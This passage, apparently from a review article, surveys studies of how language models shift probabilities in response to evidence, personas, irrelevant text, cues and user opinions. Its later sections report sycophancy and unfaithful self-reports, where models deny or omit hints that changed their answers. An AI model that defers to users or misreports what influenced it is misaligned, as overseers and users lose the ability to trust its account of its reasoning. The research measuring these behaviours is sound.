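Yet every model tested moved the right way on average. The mean update was positive after a result that supported the hypothesis, negative after one that opposed it, and small after an inconclusive one. The models also gave more probability to the correct answer as evidence accumulated. Their probabilities were too low but tended to move in the right direction, much like those of the constructed forecaster, which were all far too high but always moved in the right direction. Even when the mean update is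 correct, many individual updates can be in the wrong direction.

To test whether a model's updates are the right size, Igoe and colleagues compared hypotheses that the model had given similar probabilities before an update. If the updates are the right size, hypotheses whose odds the model doubled should have twice the odds of being true as hypotheses whose odds it left alone. On a logarithmic scale, this relationship is a line with a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 means that when the model multiplied the odds by 4, it should only have doubled them. A negative slope means that the model moved the wrong way. The models had slopes below 1, so they overreacted.

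The smaller models in the Metaculus and Bayesian coherence experiments instead moved too little in response to evidence. The experiments differ in their models, evidence and standards, so we cannot say that language models in general overreact or underreact.

The models in the biology experiment also misjudged which results mattered. In the drug experiments, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. Most also gave too much weight to summaries of activity across all genes, which are only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

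Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with proper scoring rules, which improved both its calibration and its ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, the improvement in calibration carried over, but the ability to tell hypotheses apart did not.

### Controlled changes to a case

A tester can also edit a case so that the correct direction is clear. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* uses records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, the model estimated the chance that the patient would need one within 24 hours. In a controlled test, the researchers kept the model's previous estimate and the earlier context fixed and made the new breathing measurements better or worse. They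 ran this test only on Qwen3-8B, using 4,545 pairs of consecutive records.

The estimate rose in 97.3% to 99.9% of cases when the measurements got worse, and fell in 86.8% to 91.9% when they improved. The table shows the average shifts in percentage points. Its last column gives the difference between the two shifts, each as a fraction of how far the estimate could have moved in that direction. A positive number means a stronger response to worsening.

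| Change in measurements | Worsening | Improving | Difference after adjusting for room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 | +0.061 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 | +0.158 |

Stronger evidence moved the model's estimates further in almost every case. The model responded more to worsening than to improvement, but adjusting for room to move reversed this difference for subtle changes. Neutral information left the estimates unchanged and repeated information changed only about 3% of them, so the shifts were not just a reaction to extra text.

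It is harder to say whether the asymmetry is a mistake. The researchers matched the worsening and improving changes in strength, but equally strong changes in measurements need not affect a patient's risk equally. A drop in blood oxygen may raise the chance of needing a ventilator by more than a similar rise lowers it. The controlled test can show that the model's answer moves in the right direction, but judging whether it moves by the right amount would require knowing the true risk for each edited record.

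Qwen3-8B nearly always moved the right way in this test, but it was a poor forecaster. On the unedited records, its AUROC was 0.545, barely above chance, and its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. It is much easier to recognize that worse breathing raises a patient's risk than to work out how high the risk is.

The model's estimate also changed when the medical evidence stayed the same. The researchers replaced its previous estimate with invented figures from 10% to 90%. Going from the lowest figure to the highest raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average, and by 24.5 points in a separate test on patients who might need drugs to support their blood pressure. The invented figures contained no information about the patient, although nothing in the model's input indicated that.

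Showing a model its own real previous estimate also increased its average error, by between 0.4 and 3.6 points in each of the eight models tested (4 to 32 billion parameters). Telling Qwen3-8B to consider the current evidence first did not reduce the error, and warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated made the error slightly larger.

A check on direction worked better. The researchers kept a forecast made with the previous estimate only if the estimate had moved it in the same direction as a clear change in the patient's breathing measurements. Otherwise, they used the forecast made without the estimate. Among predictions that the previous estimate had made better or worse, the share it made worse fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. But only 5.6% of predictions passed the check.

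## Describing who is answering: shifts toward and away from real groups

A context can also describe who is answering. Suppose a survey asks whether a town should build a new road, and 60% of adults say yes but only 45% of those over 65 do. If we ask a model to answer as an adult resident, its probability of yes should be 0.60, and adding that the resident is over 65 should lower it to 0.45. The true shift is −15 points, the measured difference between that group and all adults. Researchers use such descriptions, called personas, to try out surveys and to simulate how different readers would rate a text.

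The road question has no correct answer, so to assess calibration we can treat the model's probability as a forecast of a randomly chosen resident's answer. A model that matches the population's answers on every question is then calibrated, but a model can also be calibrated without matching them, because its errors on different questions can cancel.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) measured calibration separately from how closely a model's answer distributions match a population's. One of their tasks comes from a psychology experiment in which people judge whether a number belongs with some others. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had a lower calibration error than the version without that training when predicting individual judgments (0.017 against 0.024), but its answer distributions were further from the population's (a divergence of 0.094 against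 0.060, where 0 is a perfect match). The prompts differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the contrast.

### Profiles that push every rating the same way

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested whether describing a reader to a model shifts its ratings in the same way that real readers' ratings differ. They used 43,402 human ratings, on a five-point scale, of how intimate tweets are, how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite workplace emails are. Twenty-three open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rated the same texts, with and without a profile that gave one or two facts about the reader (gender, age, race or education).

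They scored the match between a model's distribution $p$ and a group's distribution $r$ by how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big|\sum_{j\le k} p_j - \sum_{j\le k} r_j\Big| .$$

Four men and four women rated the offensiveness of one comment in the data, which attacks laws about women's bodies. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two the middle one. Two women chose the lowest, one the middle and one the highest. The similarity between the two groups is 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, but both groups average 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 70B's average rating differed greatly between profiles, at 0.36 with a man's and 0.05 with a woman's, even though the real averages were equal.

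Eight people are too few to show how men and women differ in general, so the next table averages over all the texts. "People" is the group's average rating minus the average for everyone, and "models" is the change in the instruction-tuned models' average rating when the prompt includes the profile.

| Profile | Politeness: people | Politeness: models | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models |
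|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.001 | +0.051 | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.028 | +0.003 | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.005 | +0.020 | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Woman | +0.001 | +0.009 | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Only 5 of the 11 descriptions (these five profiles and six combinations of gender and race) moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group actually differs from the average. Based on the published averages, the count is 7 of 11 for offensiveness and 8 of 11 for intimacy. Some of these directions mean little because the group's difference is tiny, such as 0.001 for women's politeness ratings. Among groups that differ from the average by at least 0.02, the direction was right for 2 of 5 on politeness, 3 of 3 on offensiveness and 5 of 6 on intimacy.

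Yet offensiveness was the task on which profiles made the instruction-tuned models match people worse. The average similarity fell by 0.011, and for Black women it fell by 0.087. To see how a model can move the right way and match worse, let $m$ be its average rating without a profile, $\mu$ the average of all people, $\delta$ the group's deviation from $\mu$, and $\Delta$ the change that the profile causes. The error in the average rating shrinks if

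$$\lvert m + \Delta - (\mu + \delta)\rvert < \lvert m - (\mu + \delta)\rvert ,$$

which requires $\Delta$ to have the same sign as $(\mu - m) + \delta$ and to be less than twice its size. On politeness, the models started at about 0.38 and people averaged 0.58, so $\mu - m$ was 0.20, while no group's deviation was larger than 0.05. Any moderate upward push therefore brought the models closer to every group. The Asian profile raised the ratings although Asian readers rate emails as less polite than average, and the gap still narrowed from about 0.17 to 0.14.

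When the models' offensiveness ratings rose, they generally moved further from people's ratings. Across models and profiles, the correlation between the rise in ratings and the change in similarity was +0.75 on politeness and −0.93 on offensiveness.

Occhipinti and colleagues also tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models but only five of the 12 instruction-tuned ones. They conclude that instruction tuning may be a source of the harm to minority groups, since the base models improved for every group. But that improvement is weak evidence that the base models captured how the groups differ. All 11 profiles lowered the models' intimacy ratings, although six of the 11 groups described give higher ratings than average.

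### Comparing one group with another

Comparing profiles cancels out any shift that affects them all equally. On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models put the three racial groups in the right order, with Black readers giving the highest ratings and white readers the lowest, but they exaggerated the gap between those two (0.106, compared with 0.070 among real readers). On politeness, the models gave their lowest ratings when answering as the Black profile, whereas Black readers gave the highest ratings of the three groups.

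In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared shifts in models' answers with differences between groups in US survey answers. The groups differed in religious attendance, marital status, volunteering or whether they lived in a metropolitan area. Zhou and colleagues split the respondents into two halves, used one to find 141 differences of at least five percentage points, and used the other to determine the correct direction of each difference. The two halves agreed on the direction in 95% of cases. Seven open models, after their full training, matched the correct direction in 57% to 70% of cases, and three of the seven were not reliably better than chance.

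Recalibrating with a single temperature could not correct the direction of these shifts, but it improved the size of the probabilities. In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, the version that responded more to personas matched people worse, but fitting one temperature per version to human answers almost eliminated the difference. The more responsive version was always the one with more training, so the comparison can't separate responsiveness from the overconfidence that such training often causes. After recalibration, the models still closed only 12% to 29% of the gap in logarithmic score between guessing 50/50 and knowing the real distributions.

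A model that responds correctly to a persona in one test may not do so in another. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, from a list of 57, and measured the change in the log odds between two answers. They then modelled how training had altered these effects:

$$\text{effect after training} = g \times \text{effect before training}.$$

For OLMo-3, a separate multiplier $g$ for each attribute and type of task predicted the effects on new questions better than one common multiplier, though the typical error fell only from 1.05 to 1.01. Multipliers taken from another model did worse than a common one in 40 of 42 cases, even after rescaling. When the wording of the prompt changed, relearning the multipliers worked better than reusing the old ones in all six model pairs tested. Zhou and colleagues call persona effects "predictable without being portable".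 They also found that in base models, an attribute inside a full personal profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone.

Matching a group's totals on each question also doesn't show which answers its members tend to give together. Suppose half of a group supports a new road and half supports a new railway. The totals are the same whether the same people support both or nobody does. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) therefore checked both the totals and how answers go together, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. They compared persona prompts for the small model Phi-3 Mini with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of that model fine-tuned on posts from online communities such as one for Germans.

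OpinionGPT came closer to the real totals for eight of the ten groups. For each pair of questions, Williams and colleagues calculated whether groups that score high on one also score high on the other. They then correlated the models' pattern with the human one.

| | Between questions | Between 12 topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Two halves of the human respondents | 0.999 | 0.997 |

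The calculation uses only each group's average answers, so a model with exactly the right totals for every group would also get the pattern right. OpinionGPT's totals were closer, but it was worse at reproducing which groups score higher than others on related questions, so it did better on levels and worse on shifts. The models answered each question separately, so it is still unknown whether one simulated person's answers fit together. Williams and colleagues suggest generating a whole questionnaire in which each answer depends on the earlier ones.

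### In-context steerability and later training

Sorensen and colleagues use the term in-context steerability for a model's ability to override its default answer distribution in response to new information in the prompt. For example, a model might have to predict someone's next survey answer from their previous ones. This differs from using examples in a prompt to bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation.

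They collected more than 90 tasks that require steerability and compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On ordinary ability tests in the same format, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result that fits this pattern. Instruction-tuned models do best at simulating people on tasks where most people agree, and base models do best on tasks where people disagree.

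Spectrum Tuning is a method for improving steerability that trains a base model on texts that usually begin with a description of a source, such as a survey respondent, followed by many examples from that source in random order. The logarithmic score applies only to the model's predictions of the answers. The model scores best by spreading its probability over everything such a source might say on the first answer, then updating correctly on earlier answers as it predicts later ones.

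These are results for Gemma 3 12B on data it had not seen in this training. The first three columns cover predictions of individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, and the last measures divergence from populations' answers to a different set of opinion questions. Lower is better except for accuracy.

| Version | Accuracy | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Divergence from populations |
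|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 | 0.094 |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 | 0.270 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 | 0.077 |

Across the three model families, Spectrum Tuning gave a better logarithmic score than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but accuracy was unchanged in 10 of those. It matched populations better in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one.

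Overconfidence probably accounts for much of the instruction-tuned model's poor score in the table. Temperature scaling could reduce it but would not reverse the drops in accuracy elsewhere. None of these measures isolates the direction of a shift. A better score after several examples could come from a better starting forecast, a better update or both.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured the response to context more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. They then gave the models new everyday dilemmas, told them to answer from each side, and counted a question as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

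The models started out highly steerable. With more training, they increasingly chose the trained side even when told to take the other one, including on topics absent from the training. When steering failed, the models usually failed to recognize which answer expressed the requested view, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Training the final Llama models on recognition questions alone raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%. These models largely kept their trained preference when the prompt named no side. The recognition questions resembled the steering prompts, which may account for some of the recovery.

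This training was deliberately one-sided, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to commercial models trained on many goals at once. The prompts also stated the view to take. A model told only that a reader is Asian must also know how Asian readers' ratings differ from other people's, and something other than later training may limit that knowledge. In Zhou and colleagues' survey test, base models got the direction of group differences right 54% to 70% of the time, about the same as the fully trained versions. Later training changed the result significantly only for Llama-3.1, which improved by 16 percentage points.

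### Whether survey answers are a fair standard

The true shift for a demographic group is a difference in how often people give each answer, so it exists however much the group's members disagree. Fröhling and colleagues report earlier findings that agreement between people with the same basic demographics is around 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and that persona attributes usually explain less than 10% of the variation in how people label texts. This much disagreement is a good reason not to treat a group's average as any member's opinion. It also implies that the shift will often be small and that a model should keep most of the variety in its answers. Williams and colleagues found that persona prompts often collapsed a group's distribution onto a single answer instead.

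*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes a way to keep that variety. To simulate Moldova, for instance, the researchers turn many real Moldovans' survey answers into personas, have the model answer as each one, and average the distributions. This requires survey data from the population, which a user with only a demographic label doesn't have.

The standard is uncertain for small groups. Many of the texts in Occhipinti and colleagues' data had only one Black or Asian rater. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that a persona's effect depends on the question and the group, and that results for small groups are unstable.

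The choice and wording of questions matter too. Williams and colleagues point out that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that its multiple-choice format leaves out nuance. The 95% agreement in Zhou and colleagues' test doesn't address this, because both halves of the respondents answered the same questions. Models are also sensitive to wording. When Occhipinti and colleagues presented the profile as an interview in which the reader describes themselves, the instruction-tuned models matched each of the 16 groups less closely than they did with no profile.

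Comparing groups removes some of the effect of wording, but not all of it. If a leading question adds 10 points to everyone's support for the road, support becomes 70% in the whole population and 55% among people over 65, and the true shift is still −15 points. If it instead adds 4 points in the whole population and 20 points among people over 65, support becomes 64% and 65%, and the true shift becomes +1 point. A model therefore has to answer the same question, in the same words, as the people it is compared with.

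## Context that should not change the answer, and whether models notice its influence

If someone pastes a cake recipe above a question about tomorrow's weather, the model's forecast should not change. Any systematic change is an error, and a tester can detect it without knowing the correct chance of rain.

### Meaningless text

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings in front of benchmark questions. They asked eight models each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten random texts. The share of correct replies estimates the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so the change in that share is the model shift for that answer. The table shows some results in percentage points. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

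| Model and test | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Average size of change | Average loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MMLU-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

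The last two columns would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because chance differences don't cancel when we ignore their sign. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise from the replies without extra text and subtracted it.

Let $G$ be the total gain on questions that improved and $L$ the total loss on questions that got worse, each divided by the number of all questions. Then

$$\text{average change} = G - L, \qquad \text{average size of change} = G + L .$$

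For DeepSeek, $G$ is about 2.5 points and $L$ about 2.3, so accuracy hardly changes although many answers do. The measure can still miss some movement because each question's change is averaged over ten random texts, so increases in the probability of the correct answer under some texts also cancel decreases under others.

The changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so knowing which questions the added text disturbed in one model doesn't help predict which it will disturb in another. A model's uncertainty about a question before the text was added modestly predicted how much its answer would change (a rank correlation of 0.21), but barely predicted whether the change would help or hurt. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the problem. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, it cut the average size of the change from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the loss in the worst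 tenth from 19.7 to 6.4.

Irrelevant text can also push many answers in the same direction. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 11 models judge code, forum comments and meals after a series of verdicts on other items in the same conversation. When the earlier verdicts were mostly negative, they moved later answers 1.62 times as far as when they were mostly positive, and even a balanced mix moved answers toward "no". Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50. Temkit's simplest remedy is to judge each item in a new conversation.

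### Invented evidence on unpredictable questions

With only public price data, predicting whether a stock will close higher in ten trading days is close to a coin toss, so adding such data should barely change a forecast. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models 40 questions of this kind. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know.

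| What the model saw | Share of replies that gave an answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel raised the models' willingness to answer by 48 points but hardly changed their stated probabilities, whose average distance from 50% went from 4.7 to 7.7 points. With the full panel, only 7.5% of replies gave an answer at least 15 points away from 50%. Some answers that Aggarwal counts as failures may not be, since a client who wanted a probability might reasonably accept "52%". But the answers given with the full panel had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 that always saying 50% would have scored.

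The figures in these panels were real. In a separate experiment with 24 price events, Aggarwal replaced every figure on the panel with one from another date, keeping only the asset's name. Models answered 36.8% of the time with the replacement panel and 37.6% with the real one. The baseline rate was 24.5%, but Aggarwal describes the baseline condition as a short panel in one place and as no panel in another. Since the replacement figures were consistent with one another, the models could not distinguish them from real ones and should have responded equally to both. The models were wrong to treat either panel as a reason to answer, because the question could not be settled from either one.

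The averages also combine very different models. Four of the 12 never answered in this experiment, three almost always did, and three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. In the original experiment, the models answered 54.0% of the time with a full panel, but 10.2% when told to decide first whether the question was knowable.

Aggarwal found a similar rise for rain ten days ahead, but that case is less clear. The panel included a weather model's rain probability, and such forecasts have some skill even at ten days. The true shift was therefore probably not zero, and a model that repeated the weather model's figure may have been right to do so.

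### Cues toward each option

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested whether opposite cues shift a model's choices equally. For each choice between two options, they ran the model with no cue, with a cue toward A, and with the same cue reworded to favour B. In one task, the model chooses which of two groups of people to save, and the cue might be a claim that survey respondents preferred one group. They also used BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices. They tested models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

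A cue shifted the share of choices by 15.0 points on average in the rescue task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Running the same prompts again without a cue changed the shares by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. In an extreme case, DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time with no cue. Adding a single sentence about what a helpful AI assistant would favour changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

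A model that looks neutral without a cue can respond very unevenly to pressure. Here are two invented models.

| Share choosing A | No cue | Cue toward A | Cue toward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields equally to both cues | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Yields only toward A | 50% | 90% | 55% |

The baseline cannot distinguish the models because it measures only the probability each gives without the cue, and the shift also depends on the probability with the cue. The baseline also can't show that the cue toward B makes the second model choose A more often, an effect Blandfort and colleagues call a backfire.

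They measure asymmetry as the difference between the two shifts in log odds, each measured toward the option its cue favours. For the model that yields equally, both shifts are 0.85, so the asymmetry is zero. For the other model, the shifts are 2.20 toward A and −0.20 toward B. Among conditions whose baseline was not detectably different from 50%, the asymmetry was statistically significant in 44.4% on the rescue task and 39.3% on BBQ. After correcting for the large number of tests, these figures were 43.0% and 28.6%. On DailyDilemmas, the figure was only 8.8% before correction, but its two options represent different values, so an even split is harder to interpret as neutrality.

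Backfires, or shifts against the cue, made up 17.7% of the significant effects on the rescue task, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. GPT-5.2 without reasoning produced many of them. About three quarters of its significant shifts on both the rescue task and BBQ were backfires, whereas DeepSeek had almost none. When models reasoned before choosing, the reasoning in backfire cases often mentioned fairness or discrimination, which suggests that the models were overcorrecting for pressure they treated as improper.

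It is harder to say which of these shifts are errors, because nobody can measure the correct probability of choosing one group over another. We impose the standard that the cue should have no effect. An uneven response may even be desirable. On BBQ, models associated negative traits with low-income people 68% of the time without a cue, and cues moved them away from that stereotype much more easily than further toward it.

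### A user's opinion

A user's opinion can be evidence, like a recommendation from any other source. So not every move in a model's answer toward the user's view is sycophancy, which means excessive agreement with the user.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested three small models on multiple-choice questions with hints from a professor, a friend or a dog. Except at extreme starting probabilities, hints shifted the log odds of the hinted answer by roughly the same amount on average, though individual questions varied a lot. A constant shift is appropriate for a source of fixed reliability, but a dog's opinion on an exam question should cause no shift.

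*BASIL* separates sycophancy from a response to the opinion itself by asking a model for the same probability with three different prompts. The first prompt gives only the evidence, the second adds a belief held by a named third party, and the third attributes that belief to the user instead. The change from the first answer to the second shows how the model responds to someone holding that view, and any further change in the third comes from that person being the user. The tasks include predicting how conversations will end and judging whether actions are moral. The table shows average shifts in log odds toward the stated belief.

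| Model | When a third party holds the belief | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.323 | +0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.083 | +0.069 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.264 | +0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | +0.624 |

From a starting point of 50%, GPT-4o mini's figures correspond to a rise to 58% when a third party holds the belief and to 60% when the user does. Comparing only the starting point with the user's version would attribute all 10 points to sycophancy, even though 8 of them also appear with a third party's belief. For Llama, the same calculation gives 48% for a third party's belief and 63% for the user's, so its shift depends almost entirely on who holds the belief.

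This comparison assumes that the user and the third party are equally likely to be right. That is reasonable for a stranger's moral dilemma, but not for a question about the user's own family, where the user knows more and their opinion should shift the model's answer more. The third version could also make sycophancy look smaller than it is, because mentioning only one outside opinion may already hint at what the user thinks.

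*BASIL* also measures whether the user's opinion moves the model's probability further from the one Bayes' rule gives when applied to the model's own prior and likelihoods. That calculation includes the evidence but not the opinion, so any response to the opinion counts as unjustified. Suppose Bayes' rule gives 0.80, the model's answer is 0.65, and the user's agreement raises it to 0.75. The error shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05, though the model moved for a bad reason. If Bayes' rule had given 0.60, the same move would have increased the error.

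The researchers report that sycophancy increases the error when a model's probability is already above the Bayesian one. Their selection of cases guarantees this result, because they count only cases where the user's opinion raised the model's probability further. The results over all cases are more informative. When models stated a single probability, the error rose significantly for two small Llama models and did not change significantly for the other four.

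Recalibration could not remove the sycophancy. *BASIL* corrects the model's starting probability and then multiplies the odds of its later probabilities by the same factor. This leaves differences in log odds unchanged, apart from small effects at the ends of the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a total shift of 0.152 both before and after recalibration.

Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on its most Bayesian answers made it less sensitive to who held an opinion but more sensitive to the opinion itself. The extra shift for a user's belief fell from 1.163 to 0.120, while the shift for a third party's belief rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The total shift for a user's belief, which is the sum of the two, therefore fell by only about a third.

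### Misleading passages

A false passage in a prompt is also evidence, as long as the model can't tell that it is false. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and a passage from a source that is right 90% of the time says "no". The odds of "no" rise from 1:4 to 9:4, which is a probability of 69%. The model is right to change its answer to "no" even if the passage is false. But it should be less certain of "no" than it was of "yes", because the passage conflicts with its own knowledge.

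Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, found the opposite change in confidence. They tested three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, asking each question 15 times with no passage, a correct passage, or a passage that another model had rewritten to support a wrong answer. Correct passages made the models more accurate and more confident. With misleading passages, the models answered most questions wrong almost every time. When a model mostly answered a question correctly without a passage but mostly got it wrong after reading a misleading one, its measured uncertainty was generally lower for the wrong answers than for the right ones.

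Two details weaken this as evidence of overconfidence. The uncertainty measure uses the model's raw scores for the parts of the answer where it was most certain, so it is not a probability that the answer is correct. The prompt used when adding passages also told the model to answer strictly from the sources provided, so the model could be rightly confident about what a passage states without being confident that it is true.

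A model that is well calibrated in ordinary use would look poorly calibrated in this test, where every passage is false. If 90% of the passages it is usually given are right, and it assigns 90% confidence to whatever they state, its confidence matches its accuracy. In the test, it would still state 90% confidence but would always be wrong.

### Whether models report what moved them

A tester can ask a model whether a cue affected its answer and compare its reply with the measured shift. Blandfort and colleagues did this after a sample of choices. In 78% of the backfire trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. Most of these trials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had few backfires, but in 92% of those on the rescue task it acknowledged that the cue had affected its choice.

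A model's denial that a cue influenced it can be true of a single choice even when the cue has an effect overall. If a cue toward A lowers the share choosing A from 50% to 30%, it may have changed only 20 of every 100 choices, and the model might have made the other 80 without it. GPT-5.2's denials are false if they mean that the cue didn't affect its probabilities, but the 78% figure doesn't show how many are false if they mean only that the cue didn't change that particular choice.

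Studies that ask each question with and without the cue avoid much of this difficulty. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested 11 leading models on questions that came with a user's suggestion. Nine of them credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it influenced their answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) added hints toward wrong answers to medical questions, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 72% to 82% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of the cases with a wrong hint, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

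A model may mention a hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open reasoning model. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the model mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases, and in neither in only 2.4%. When the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, the model mentioned it only in the reasoning in 72.2% of cases, compared with 62.7% for hints such as a leaked answer key. These counts rely on keywords, so a mention does not show that the model recognised the hint's effect.

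A model should also not report being influenced by cues that had no effect. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints changed the answers of 12 reasoning models in 20.2% to 44.6% of cases on average, depending on the model. A model that always denied being influenced would therefore be right more than half the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct reports among influenced answers and the share among uninfluenced ones, so constant denial scores 0.50. *Did the Model Use That?* reports that a model trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 in its reasoning but 0.50 in its final answers, which means the final answers gave readers no information about whether the suggestion mattered.

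Models can also underestimate how much their answers will shift. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked vision-language models, which take pictures and text, to predict how their answers with one of two inputs would differ from their answers with both. The original instructions said that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input added nothing, which might have encouraged low predictions. Removing that sentence for two models raised the median predicted rate of change on one dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%. But across four alternative wordings, the actual rate was still higher than the predicted rate in 52 of 64 comparisons.

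### Whether accurate reports need privileged access

People usually assume they know their own minds in a way outsiders can't. A model with this kind of privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even if the other model has learned from the first model's past answers.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Llama 70B, trained on records of its own behaviour, predicted simple features of its answers, such as the second character, with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, trained on the same records, reached 31.8%. Binder and colleagues took this gap as evidence of introspection.

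Llama's advantage in predicting its own behaviour disappeared when the question was whether hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Guessing the most common response would have given 50%, so both models had learned something about how context affected Llama's answers.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned whether better self-prediction shows introspection. Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o is a very different model. Song and colleagues compared 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which of two words was a better continuation,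 and compared its replies with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the text. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than expected from the similarity between models. These models had not been trained to predict themselves, so the result leaves open whether such training can create privileged access.

A model doesn't need privileged access to report an influence accurately if the influence is common enough. It could learn from its training data that models tend to move toward a user's suggestion, apply that generalisation to itself, and usually be right. GPT-4o's 76.5% shows how well an outsider can do with records of a particular model. This method would fail for GPT-5.2's backfires if the model assumed that cues attract, because most of its significant shifts on two of the tasks were away from the cue. It would also fail if the model described how a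 fair assistant should behave instead of how it does behave, which may be one reason it denies being influenced.

The effects of random letter strings on particular answers were uncorrelated between models, so no general theory of how models behave could predict them. A model would need either privileged access to its own workings or detailed records of its own behaviour. Its uncertainty before seeing the text would be little help in predicting which way its answer would move. It could also measure the effect by running fresh copies of itself many times with and without the text, if it had a tool for doing so.
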